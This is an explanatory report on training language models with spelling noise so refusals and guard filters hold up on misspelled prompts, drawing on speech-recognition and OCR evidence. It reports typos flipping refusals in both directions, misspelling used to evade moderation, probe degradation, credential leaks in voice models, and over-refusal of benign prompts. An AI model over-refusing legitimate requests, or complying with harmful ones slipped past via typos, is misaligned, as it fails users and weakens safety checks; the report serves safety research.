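# Noise augmentation in safety training: evidence from speech recognition and OCR

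## What is noise augmentation, and what would it mean to close a robustness gap?

Noise augmentation means training machine-learning systems on deliberately damaged inputs. A developer uses a program to corrupt the input of a training example and keeps the original label or target answer. For instance, a speech recogniser has to transcribe a sentence with traffic noise mixed in. Developers of optical character recognition (OCR), which converts page images into text, use blurred or speckled images in the same way. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, trace the idea back to work from the early 1990s.

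Noise augmentation has a newer use in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the requests in that training are mostly spelled correctly. Real users make typing errors, and a model sometimes answers a misspelled harmful request that it would refuse if it were spelled correctly. One proposed remedy is to add artificial spelling errors to the refusal data. A few lines of code can misspell a million prompts, but it is unclear whether the model then copes with misspelling in general or only with the errors that the code produces. The model might also start to refuse harmless requests that contain typos. Few experiments test this on safety training directly, so much of the evidence has to come from speech recognition, OCR and machine translation.

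### How a model learns to refuse

A base model, which has only learned to predict the next piece of text, does not consistently refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse later, often by supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x with a target answer y, training lowers the loss −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to the target answer. If the training data pairs harmful prompts with refusals and benign prompts with helpful answers, the model learns to refuse the former and answer the latter. Refusal training is one part of harmlessness training, the wider effort to keep a model from causing harm.

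Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tested a standard version of the recipe on three small open models. They trained the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers mixed with 1,000 toxic prompts, which were paired with safe refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of toxic test prompts, and the smallest refused more than 75%. But the refusal rate also rose above 20% for prompts that only look toxic, such as "How to kill a python process", which is a question about software. Refusing a harmless prompt like this is called over-refusal.

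The two rates rose together throughout training. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training on one prompt raises the probability of the same answer to a second prompt, roughly in proportion to how similar the two are to the model. They measure this similarity using gradients, the directions in which each prompt pushes the model's parameters. This is how a thousand refusals can teach a model to refuse harmful requests it never saw, and how refusal also spreads to the python question. Nothing in the mechanism is specific to clean spelling, so one would expect it to work on misspelled prompts too.

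Refusal sets vary widely in size. For a small controlled experiment, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) used 80 harmful requests, paired in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 benign instructions with full answers. The open training recipe *Tulu 3* (2024) has about 111,000 prompts under safety and non-compliance, or 12% of the 939,344 prompts in its fine-tuning mix. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a richer format in *Safety Mid-Training*, storing each prompt with a safe or unsafe label, a reference answer and sometimes a note on how the prompt tries to get round a model's training. The label needs thought because, as one of their examples shows, the knowledge that helps someone recover their own account also helps a thief enter it. The two requests differ in intent and consequence, but often not in vocabulary.

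### Why the prompts are mostly well spelled

A language model wrote many of the harmful prompts in these sets. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a generator starts with a topic, narrows it to a subtopic and then a specific intent, and finally writes a request in the voice of a persona. A second step turns each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a benign counterpart, which it should answer. The method gives fine control over where the refusal boundary lies, but it is not designed to vary spelling errors.

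Language models tend to write more tidily than people do. *TRACER* (2026) reports that typos, fillers and unfinished utterances are common in real customer-service dialogues but often missing from simulated ones, and it describes the simulated users as "too clean". In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based grammar checker over 1,000 real chatbot conversations and simulated versions of the same tasks. The error rate was 9.17 for real users and between 2 and 3 for users simulated by GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3. For GPT-5.2 it was 6.5 to 9.9, depending on the persona the model received, so tidiness varies by model and may fade with newer ones.

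The claim that refusal data is "mostly well spelled" is an inference from how developers build the data, not a count of typos. The conversations that Liu and colleagues checked concern ordinary tasks such as writing a CV, and the checker flags grammar as well as spelling. Some safety sets also contain real user messages. The survey *The Scales of Justitia* (2025) notes that the training data of WildGuard, a guard model (a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe), combines synthetic prompts with real conversations. In the Tülu mix, 100,000 prompts from real chatbot users are in the general category, outside the safety part. If the typos are concentrated there, the model sees misspelled text mainly paired with helpful answers, which could make the problem worse. This is a guess, but it could be tested.

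### Four edits, and what a typo does to the tokens

Orthographic noise is character-level variation in spelling. Most programs that produce it combine four basic edits, which Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate on the word "whale":

| Edit | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | one character disappears | whle |
| Insertion | an extra character appears at a random position | wxhale |
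| Substitution | a random character replaces one of the letters | whalz |
| Swap | two neighbouring characters change places | wahle |

A human reader barely slows down at any of these. For a language model the change is larger, because the model does not receive letters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. Frequent words usually have a token of their own. A misspelled word rarely does, so the tokeniser assembles it from fragments. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give the example of "development", a single token when correctly spelled:

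| Typed | Tokens |
|---|---|
| development | development |
| develpoment (swap) | de · vel · p · oment |
| develoment (deletion) | de · vel · oment |
| develfopment (insertion) | dev · elf · op · ment |

The fragments a misspelled word is split into depend on the tokeniser. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". A byte-level tokeniser produces the same six pieces for "doctro" as for "doctor", with the last two swapped. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that tokenisers which keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to noise.

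A typo changes a word's letters and also lengthens its token sequence. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates these effects by comparing "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg", with the correctly spelled "young" forced into two pieces, "y" and "oung". Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama 2 7B, checking which vocabulary entry the model's internal state most resembled at the last fragment of a word. When they split a correctly spelled word, the state matched the original word in over 80% of cases at the best layer. With a typo, the figure was about 40%. So the model often recovers the original word internally, but wrong letters do more harm than extra splits.

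Some typos mislead models without changing the number of tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models they tested got it wrong, even though each word has its own token.

### Whose errors, and whose labels

The four edits are synthetic noise, which a program produces from a rule. Natural noise consists of errors that people, microphones or scanners make. The two categories overlap, since a program can produce any error that a person can. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) therefore adds a hybrid category for real misspellings that a researcher collects and a program inserts into clean sentences. Much of what the literature calls natural noise is of this type, including the test data of Karpukhin and colleagues, who took error pairs from sources such as Wikipedia's edit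 history. The misspellings in such data are real, but their frequency and placement are artificial.

Synthetic noise also varies in how closely it imitates human errors. *How Important is \`Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) models the phonetic guesses and confused letter sequences of particular groups of writers, and uses uniformly random edits as a control. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses keyboard layout to limit substitutions to letters a typist might plausibly hit by mistake, but states that its inputs do not represent naturally occurring writing.

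Whatever the source of the noise, a developer has to choose the augmentation distribution, which is the kinds, rates and strengths of noise used in training. Karpukhin and colleagues left each token clean with 60% probability and applied each of the four edits with 10% probability, resampling on every pass through the data. Held-out noise is noise that appears only in the test.

Noise augmentation corrupts the prompt x but keeps the target answer y, so the loss becomes −log p(y | c(x)), where c is a random corruption from the augmentation distribution. This input noise differs from label noise, which means wrong target answers, such as a helpful reply paired with a harmful prompt. Noise augmentation is sound as long as y is still the right answer to c(x), which may not be true under heavy corruption. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* warns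 that, at the highest of its three noise levels, information critical to the task may no longer be recoverable.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) calls an edit intent-preserving if a human reader takes both versions to express the same intent, and behaviour-preserving if the model's response stays the same. Developers who use noise augmentation assume that their edits preserve intent, and try to train the model so that the edits also preserve behaviour. A language model judged that intent was preserved in 94.6% of the paper's pairs of clean and misspelled prompts. If a developer trained on the misspelled prompts from the other 5.4% with the clean prompts' labels, some of those labels could be wrong, which would add label noise to the training data.

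### What speech and OCR can and cannot tell

Noise augmentation works in speech recognition and OCR because the correct answer is still known after the input is corrupted. Someone who adds café chatter to a recording still knows which words the speaker said. Both fields score results against a reference text. Speech recognition usually uses word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Both fields have measured the effect of noise for decades, and Sperduti and Moreo count a 2005 study of OCR errors among the pioneering work on language processing that tolerates misspellings.

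The comparison with speech recognition and OCR is weaker when it comes to labels. A transcript has one right answer, apart from minor differences such as punctuation, but the decision to refuse a request depends on a judgement about what somebody wants and what would follow from helping. Two prompts used by Lu and colleagues show how fine that judgement can be. In their data, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" is labelled benign, while "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" is labelled toxic. Competent readers could disagree about the second label, and acoustic measurements would not settle the disagreement.

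Spelling can also be evidence of intent, unlike traffic noise, which carries no information about the sentence it covers. Sperduti and Moreo describe writers who misspell words on purpose to get past spam filters and content moderation. Others do it innocently, such as by stretching "wow" for emphasis. If a developer adds typos to harmful prompts and keeps the refusals, each label is correct, but the model may still learn to associate typos with harm. Speech recognition has no equivalent problem, because a recogniser cannot decline to transcribe.

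Audio noise and text noise also differ physically. A little hiss changes a waveform only slightly, but one wrong letter can replace a token with three others or with a different word. Speech and OCR are therefore good guides to whether training on one noise helps with another, but poor guides to what happens to benign users.

### A test for closing and shifting

Let H(n) be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses under noise type n, and B(n) the share of benign prompts that it refuses under the same noise. The underlying prompts are identical in every condition, and "clean" means no added noise. The robustness gap for n is

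G(n) = H(clean) − H(n).

A model that refuses 95% of clean harmful prompts and 80% of misspelled ones has a gap of 15 percentage points.

The gap alone is a poor target, because it is zero for a model that refuses everything and also for one whose refusal rate on clean harmful prompts has fallen to its rate on misspelled ones. Training closes a gap only if G(n) falls for trained, held-out and natural noise, H(clean) does not fall materially, and B(n) does not rise materially under any condition, including clean input. Training shifts a gap if G(n) falls for the trained noise but stays the same or grows for some other noise, or if benign refusals rise, or if H(clean) drops. Experimenters should set a threshold for a material change, say two points, before looking at the results.

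H(n) also measures refusal, not harm. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) scores the two separately because a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. The distinction matters more than usual with misspelled prompts, since a model may misread the garbled word and answer a different, harmless question, which lowers H(n) without producing a harmful response. Reporting the rate of harmful responses alongside H(n) would identify these cases.

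In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on text with adjacent-key substitutions (noise A), then tests it on noise A and on missing spaces (noise B), which the training data did not contain.

| Invented figures, in % | H before | H after | Gap before | Gap after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95 | 95 | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| Noise A (trained) | 80 | 93 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
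| Noise B (held out) | 78 | 79 | 17 | 16 | 5 | 5 |

By the definition above, this gap has shifted. It has almost disappeared for noise A, but for noise B it has changed by one percentage point, or two prompts in a test of 200 harmful prompts. Benign users who make a typo now get a refusal one time in seven, up from one in 25.

Suppose the developer reports only the average gap over both noise types, which falls from 16 points to 9. This average doesn't show how progress against misspelling is split between the two types. A model with a gap of 9 points on each would have the same average but behave quite differently. The average also depends on the mix of noises in the test. With four variants of noise A and one of noise B, and the same gaps for each type, it would fall from 15.4 points to 4.8, although users who drop their spaces would be no better off. Because the average covers only harmful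 prompts, it also doesn't reflect the refusals of benign ones.

Averaging can also mask differences in real measurements. David and colleagues tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, for detecting malicious prompts. They measured the share of malicious prompts caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. A probe that reads a single position lost 12.0 percentage points when a few typos were clustered near the end of the message, and 6.9 points when every second word contained a typo. A probe that pools the whole message lost 0.3 points with the clustered typos and 16.8 with the spread-out ones. Averaged over the two conditions, the losses are 9.4 and 8.6 points, which makes the probes look almost equally robust.

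## How much do misspellings change refusals and safety filters?

### How common misspellings are

Papers on typos often cite a figure of "over 40%" for real prompts. David and colleagues, for example, give it as the share of user inputs with typing or grammatical errors. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the figure and used GPT-4 to look for noise in 500 inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It counted typos, grammatical mistakes and content unrelated to the user's main question as noise, so the share of prompts with misspellings could be well below 40%.

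Lumping typos and grammatical mistakes together matters because they affect models to different degrees. When Wang and colleagues added noise to exam questions, the models they tested handled grammatical mistakes better than typos. The researchers suggest this is because models see plenty of bad grammar in training.

*PromptSet* (2024) gives a narrower count, covering only prompts that programmers wrote into their software. A spell checker flagged close to 28,000 errors, but many were names and programming terms. Removing capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989. Two authors checked 200 of these by hand and judged only 33% to 40% to be real errors, which implies a typo in about one prompt in eight. People typing into a chat window probably make more mistakes, because programmers can reread and correct a prompt before they ship it.

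Neither count covers harmful requests specifically. Those requests may contain more misspellings than average if the people making them are upset or in a hurry, or fewer if they paste in text that someone else prepared.

### Refusals change in both directions

David and colleagues tested directly whether typos change refusals. They gave three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B) 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set, and 50 benign prompts. Each model answered a clean version of every prompt and two noisy ones. Light noise averaged about three edits per message, such as a slip to a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. Heavy noise put a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each noisy answer with the clean one. It declined to judge one biosecurity prompt, leaving 294 of the 300 harmful pairs.

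The refusal decision changed in 27 of those 294 pairs (9.2%). The model moved towards refusal in 12 and towards compliance in 15. If each change were a complete switch, the refusal rate would fall by about one percentage point. The robustness gap G(n) would then look negligible because most of the changes cancel out. The split is also no evidence that typos generally push the model towards compliance, since 27 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 70% of the time.

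These totals pool light and heavy noise, which affected the answers quite differently. Across harmful and benign prompts, the judge rated about 88% of answers under light noise as equivalent to the answers to clean prompts, and about 66% under heavy noise. Few people misspell half their words, so light noise is closer to ordinary use.

Some of the changes are also hard to classify. Llama refused in one line when asked in clean text for the first step in breaking into the Pentagon. When the request had heavy typos, it declined to help with a break-in but described the building's barriers, access control and biometric systems. David and colleagues treat this as a failure of safety training, though another judge might call it a partial refusal.

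Refusals also vary when nobody adds typos. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. For 32% of the prompts, at least one run produced a different decision. With a different judge model, the share was 27.3%. Neither figure is a direct baseline for the 9.2%, because each prompt had 20 chances to change instead of one. David and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain their 27 changes. But the variation across runs suggests that many harmful prompts are close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, where almost any small change could change the decision.

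Rewording a prompt can also change whether a model refuses. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mostly kept refusing after small changes that preserved a prompt's meaning, but the exceptions were unevenly spread and depended partly on the kind of output requested. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested both typos and paraphrases of harmful queries on several open models. They also saw changes in both directions, including unsafe answers that turned into refusals. Isolating the effect of spelling would require a control in which the prompts change by a similar amount but contain no errors.

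Benign prompts have had less attention. David and colleagues tracked changed refusals only for harmful prompts, so their comparison doesn't measure B(n), the refusal rate on benign prompts. In an example from *E-Bench* (2024), Llama 2-chat 7B suggested Google searches about coding when asked. When the same request contained several typos, the model warned the user against offensive language and inappropriate searches, then suggested a search about mental health. This is a single answer from an old model, so it doesn't show how often benign users get such a response.

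### Guard models under noise

Many chatbots also use a guard model to filter prompts and answers. The most detailed test of guard models under spelling noise is in *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025). The team built a Polish test set of 900 items, 700 unsafe and 200 safe, then made a noisy copy by applying 1 to 20 random alterations to each item, including keyboard typos, OCR errors and changed diacritics (the marks in letters such as ą and ł).

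The number of alterations understates the noise because a single alteration can replace every Polish letter that has a diacritic with its plain Latin equivalent. This is the main reason the clean and noisy versions differ by 54 character edits on average, or about 8% of the text. Most of the dataset consists of answers written by language models, so the test is better evidence about filtering noisy text in general than about misspelled requests from users.

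Krasnodębska and colleagues trained three models on progressively larger datasets, without deliberately adding noise to any of them. HerBERT is a small Polish language model, Llama Guard 3 is Meta's guard model, and Llama-PLLuM is a Llama model adapted to Polish. The first dataset had 6,487 Polish items with human-checked labels. The second added 8,029 items machine-translated from WildGuard's data, and the third added another 135,497 from PolyGuard, also translated.

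They scored the models with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag and recall R is the share of items deserving a flag that the model flags. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes. A model that labeled everything unsafe would score about 0.44.

| Model | Training data | Clean F1 | Noisy F1 | Difference |
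|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT | Polish set | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.014 |
| HerBERT | + WildGuard | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.030 |
| HerBERT | + WildGuard + PolyGuard | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.056 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Polish set | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.107 |
| Llama Guard 3 | + WildGuard | 0.886 | 0.789 | 0.097 |
| Llama Guard 3 | + WildGuard + PolyGuard | 0.938 | 0.814 | 0.124 |
| Llama-PLLuM | Polish set | 0.815 | 0.721 | 0.094 |
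| Llama-PLLuM | + WildGuard | 0.891 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| Llama-PLLuM | + WildGuard + PolyGuard | 0.929 | 0.748 | 0.181 |

With the largest dataset, all three models did better on clean text than with the smallest, but the gap between their clean and noisy scores was also wider. As the dataset grew, HerBERT's noisy score fell at each step, Llama Guard's rose at each step, and Llama-PLLuM's rose and then fell. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that more data helps the two Llama-based models generalise to noisy text. This is true of Llama Guard, but true of Llama-PLLuM only until its noisy score started to fall.

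HerBERT could have become more fragile because the extra data was cleanly spelled, because it was machine-translated, or because the PolyGuard labels came from GPT-4o and Llama Guard instead of human reviewers. The 0.034 fall in its noisy score is harder to dismiss than the 0.008 rise in its clean score, which is small enough to be chance on 900 items.

Among the models tested without further training, PolyGuard-Qwen fell from 0.924 to 0.882 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.826 to 0.792. GPT-4.1 fell much further, from 0.812 to 0.559, although the smaller GPT-4.1-mini lost only 0.069. Such a large drop in the larger model is odd. It might reflect real misjudgements, but answers in an unexpected format could produce the same score.

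The filter in *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) held up much better. The Singapore government uses it to screen text, including Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and other local languages. It feeds OpenAI's text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text, into a small classifier. To test it, Tan and colleagues made five copies of each text in a Singlish benchmark and randomly changed their capitalization, punctuation and spelling. LionGuard 2's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 85.6 out of 100, while the score of OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 64.0 to 52.2.

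LionGuard 2's training data may be part of the reason. Of its 26,207 training texts, 20,333 were real online comments, which presumably contain many natural misspellings. The comparison is not enough to confirm this, because OpenAI's tool also differs in design and performed much worse on clean Singlish.

The earlier LionGuard 1 improved under noise, from 58.4 to 64.2, but this may reflect a lack of robustness. If a filter misses many harmful texts, noise that makes it flag more of everything will raise its recall and can raise its F1, while giving benign users more false alarms. F1 does not separate missed harm from false alarms, so neither study shows which kind of error the noise caused. A developer choosing a filter would need both rates.

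### Why a model can read a typo and still judge it differently

Zenity Labs, the research arm of David and colleagues' employer, summarizes their findings as "The behavior is calm; the internals are not." This overstates how stable the behavior was, given the 27 changed refusals. But the changes in the model's internals help explain how it can understand a misspelled request and still treat it differently.

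A language model repairs typos while doing everything else, without a separate spell checker to clean the text first. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* found this by asking models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The experimenters inserted stray characters into the definitions and looked for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that became more active than on clean text. They used correctly spelled but split words as a control to exclude neurons that respond only to the splitting.

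The neurons that responded to typos seem to use neighbouring word fragments in the early and late layers and the wider context in the middle layers. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, also spread their attention more broadly when a typo was present.

Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%. Switching off the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. But switching off the typo neurons also cut accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently help with ordinary language too. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy by only four percentage points on either kind of text.

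The repair also takes effect over several tokens. David and colleagues found that, at the position of a typo, the model's activation vector (the list of numbers that represents its internal state) rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of this effect remained. A second typo nearly doubled the disturbance, so scattered errors can add up even if each is minor.

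A small leftover rotation can matter if a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model refuses when a weighted sum w · x of its activation vector x exceeds some value. If a typo rotates x by an angle θ without changing its length R, the sum can change by at most

‖w‖ · 2R sin(θ/2),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message left a rotation of 4.7° at the end, so the limit is about 0.08 ‖w‖R. Typing a slash instead of the final question mark rotated the vector by 26.4°, which raises the limit to about 0.46 ‖w‖R. For comparison, the vectors for two unrelated prompts were 34.6° apart.

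Under this simplified rule, a request far above the threshold still gets a refusal, while one near it can cross in either direction, depending on which way the vector turns. That would fit the near-even split of 12 and 15. This is an inference, because the measurements are of the activations that a probe reads, and nobody has shown that these rotations caused the changed refusals. The size of the rotation alone does not predict the outcome. When a user asked for the capital of "Crance", the vector turned by 44.2° and Llama still answered Paris. In the Pentagon example, it turned by 45.8° and the answer changed.

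Typos may also affect a model's internal states in ways that have little to do with whether it understood the text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) studied errors in jamo, the letters that combine into Korean syllable blocks. These errors shifted the models' internal states in a recognisable way, distinct from the pattern for ordinary wrong answers. A linear probe could detect kinds of error that were absent from its training. If a probe can detect this signal, later layers of the model could also use it, including in decisions about refusal.

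### Voice models and current frontier models

For voice models, background noise is the closest equivalent to a typo. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same harmful requests as text, clean speech, and speech with varied accents, ages, emotions and backgrounds. Switching from text to speech did little to weaken refusals. When the requests involved no attempt at manipulation, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in text and 92.1% in clean speech.

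This is a fairly gentle test of noise. Only 30% of the varied recordings had background sound, which the researchers mixed in at 40% of the speaker's amplitude. They also discarded any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, so the recordings most likely to cause misunderstandings never reached the models. (The filter removed more clips in some accents than in others.)

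Models leaked credentials such as account numbers and API keys much more often when requests were spoken. Gemini 3 Pro leaked them in 23.9% of text requests, 77.7% of clean spoken requests and 81.2% of varied spoken requests. Most of the increase came from the move to speech, and the extra variation added only 3.5 points. In clean English speech, Gemini 3 Flash identified 98.0% of the credential requests as sensitive but still leaked the credentials in 88.8% of them.

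OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, excerpted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports "anecdotal evidence" that background noise, echoes and poor recordings made the model's safety behaviour less robust. The excerpt gives no rates. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) has many more measurements. On difficult recordings from real users, the score for handling requests about illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 for the previous voice model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1. Some of those recordings probably contain background noise, but the card does not score noisy recordings separately. It mentions "audio-specific perturbations" only as one of the areas that human testers explored.

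There is even less evidence on how typos affect the strongest text models. The refusal comparison by David and colleagues used models with roughly eight billion parameters or fewer. Larger models generally repair typos better, as the experiments with word definitions showed, which suggests a smaller effect in frontier models. But in the Korean study, typos hurt performance regardless of model size, and noisy Polish text hurt GPT-4.1's performance more than that of its smaller versions.

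*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. The combined score cannot show how typos affect either share. The index already includes harmful and harmless requests of the same type, and running them with and without typos would show the effect on each share.

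## What did adding noise do for speech recognition, and what did it cost on clean speech?

In speech recognition, the robustness gap is the word error rate (WER) on noisy recordings minus the rate on clean recordings of the same sentences. Researchers can measure quite precisely how much of the gap an augmentation removes and how many extra errors it causes on clean speech.

### How to add noise to a recording

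Balam, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Noise Robustness of an End-to-End Neural Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a typical procedure. Each time an utterance (a short stretch of recorded speech) comes up in training, their program takes these steps:

1. With probability p, it selects the utterance for augmentation. Otherwise the model trains on the unaltered recording.
2. It may convolve the selected recording with a room impulse response, which makes the speaker sound farther away.
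3. It scales a random noise clip to a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) between 0 and 30 decibels and adds it as foreground noise.
4. It adds background noise in the same way, at 10 to 40 decibels.
5. It passes the result to the model with the original transcript.

A room impulse response is what a microphone picks up from a sharp click in a room, including the echoes off the walls. Convolution combines this response with the speech signal s(t) by summing h(k) · s(t − k) over all delays k, where h(k) is the strength of the response after a delay of k. The sum adds together delayed and weakened copies of the voice, and it sounds much like speech heard from the back of a hall.

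The SNR compares the loudness of the speech with that of the noise. Loudness here means the root mean square (RMS) of the signal, a kind of average amplitude. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, write the mixture of speech s and noise n as s(t) + g · n(t) and derive the scaling factor g from the definition of the ratio:

SNR = 20 log₁₀( RMS(s) / (g · RMS(n)) )

g = ( RMS(s) / RMS(n) ) · 10^(−SNR/20)

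Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.10, a clip of café noise has an RMS of 0.05, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 decibels. The program multiplies the noise by g = 2 × 10^(−0.5), or about 0.63, which lowers its RMS to about 0.032. The speech then has roughly three times the amplitude of the noise and ten times the power. At 0 decibels, g would be 2 and the noise would be as loud as the speech. At 30 decibels, g would be 0.063 and most listeners would hardly notice the noise.

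Balam and colleagues add new noise each time an utterance appears in training, partly because storing several noisy copies of 3.9 million utterances would be impractical. This also gives the model more variety than a fixed set of copies would.

SpecAugment is a popular alternative to imitating real noise. It alters the spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. As Oglic, Cvetkovic and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Robust Waveform-Based Acoustic Models*, SpecAugment warps the grid and masks blocks of frequencies and blocks of time, so the model has to work out the words from what is left. The equivalent for text would be to blank out parts of a prompt instead of misspelling it.

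*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) compared adding noise with masking (SpecAugment) on 40 small models that recognise one-word spoken commands. The main score adds the change in accuracy on clean speech to the change on a second test set, averaged over the models. When the second set was full of noise like that used in training, adding vehicle and motor sounds scored 0.18 and SpecAugment 0.05. When it contained ordinary recordings of unfamiliar speakers, adding vehicle and motor sounds scored −0.06, a net loss of accuracy, while SpecAugment scored 0.006, almost no change.

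### What noise did for distant speech

Balam and colleagues first trained an English recogniser on 6,268 hours of speech without augmentation. They then trained it further, adding noise to 20% of utterances and passing 10% through low-quality audio codecs, which compress sound for phone calls and streaming. To test recognition of distant speech, they used audiobook sentences that other researchers had replayed and re-recorded in several rooms.

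| Test speech | WER before, % | WER after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, easier set | 3.86 | 3.98 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 10.05 | 10.11 |
| Phone calls (Switchboard) | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Phone calls (CallHome) | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Easier set re-recorded in room D105 | 29.22 | 17.57 |
| Same, room L207 | 34.45 | 21.53 |
| Same, room L212 | 14.04 | 9.92 |
| Same, room Q301 | 18.88 | 12.29 |

In room D105, which measures about 17 by 23 metres, the gap between distant and clean speech fell from 25.4 points to 13.6. Balam and colleagues report their best result as a 66% relative improvement, which is the drop in error rate divided by the new rate. Dividing by the old rate, as is more usual, gives 40%.

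Adding noise caused one extra error in about 830 words of clean speech, but prevented one error in every nine words in room D105. If all errors matter equally, adding noise is worthwhile when at least 1% of the audio is distant speech like that in D105. For room L212, where the improvement was smaller, the break-even point is about 3%.

It is less clear how new the test conditions were. No training data came from the three microphones used for testing in each room. But some of the impulse responses in training came from the same collection as the test recordings, and the paper does not state that the rooms were new to the model. The model may therefore have trained on echoes from the same rooms, recorded at other positions.

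The test of background noise was stricter in one respect, because the noise recordings came from VOiCES, a collection that the team had not used in training. They included babble, music and television. The augmented model did better here too, most clearly when the noise was loud. However, the kinds of sound were not entirely new, since one of the training collections, MUSAN, also contains music and speech.

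The same approach worked in Mandarin. Further training with phone codecs cut the WER from 12.25% to 7.52% on speech at the lower sampling rate of telephone audio, but the WER on full-quality speech rose from 6.96% to 7.16%.

### Why clean speech has to stay in the training data

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes an English and Mandarin recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. Its developers settled on adding noise to 40% of utterances. Too much noise made training harder and could worsen the results, but with too little, the system had trouble recognising speech that was faint relative to the background.

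Balam and colleagues measured this trade-off by varying p. In these runs, every augmented utterance also went through a room impulse response.

| Share augmented (p) | WER in room D105, % | WER in room L207, % | WER on clean speech, easier set, % | WER on clean speech, harder set, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.22 | 34.45 | 3.86 | 10.05 |
| 0.3 | 18.42 | 22.82 | 4.03 | 10.37 |
| 0.5 | 17.72 | 22.13 | 4.14 | 10.58 |
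| 0.7 | 17.72 | 22.13 | 4.33 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 17.45 | 21.88 | 72.91 | 55.78 |

At p = 0.3, the model achieved 92% of the improvement in room D105 that it achieved at p = 1. Raising p further helped very little and gradually worsened recognition of clean speech. (The distant-speech figures for p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 are identical in both rooms, which may be a copying error.) The final model, with p = 0.2, did better in D105 than the run with p = 0.3, so its training must have differed in other ways, and its results do not belong on the same curve.

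When trained without any unaltered speech, the recogniser could transcribe a voice from across a large room but got almost three-quarters of the words wrong when someone spoke into the microphone. It also did worse on the easier audiobook set than on the harder one, possibly because the easier recordings are cleaner and so less like the echoing speech it was trained on.

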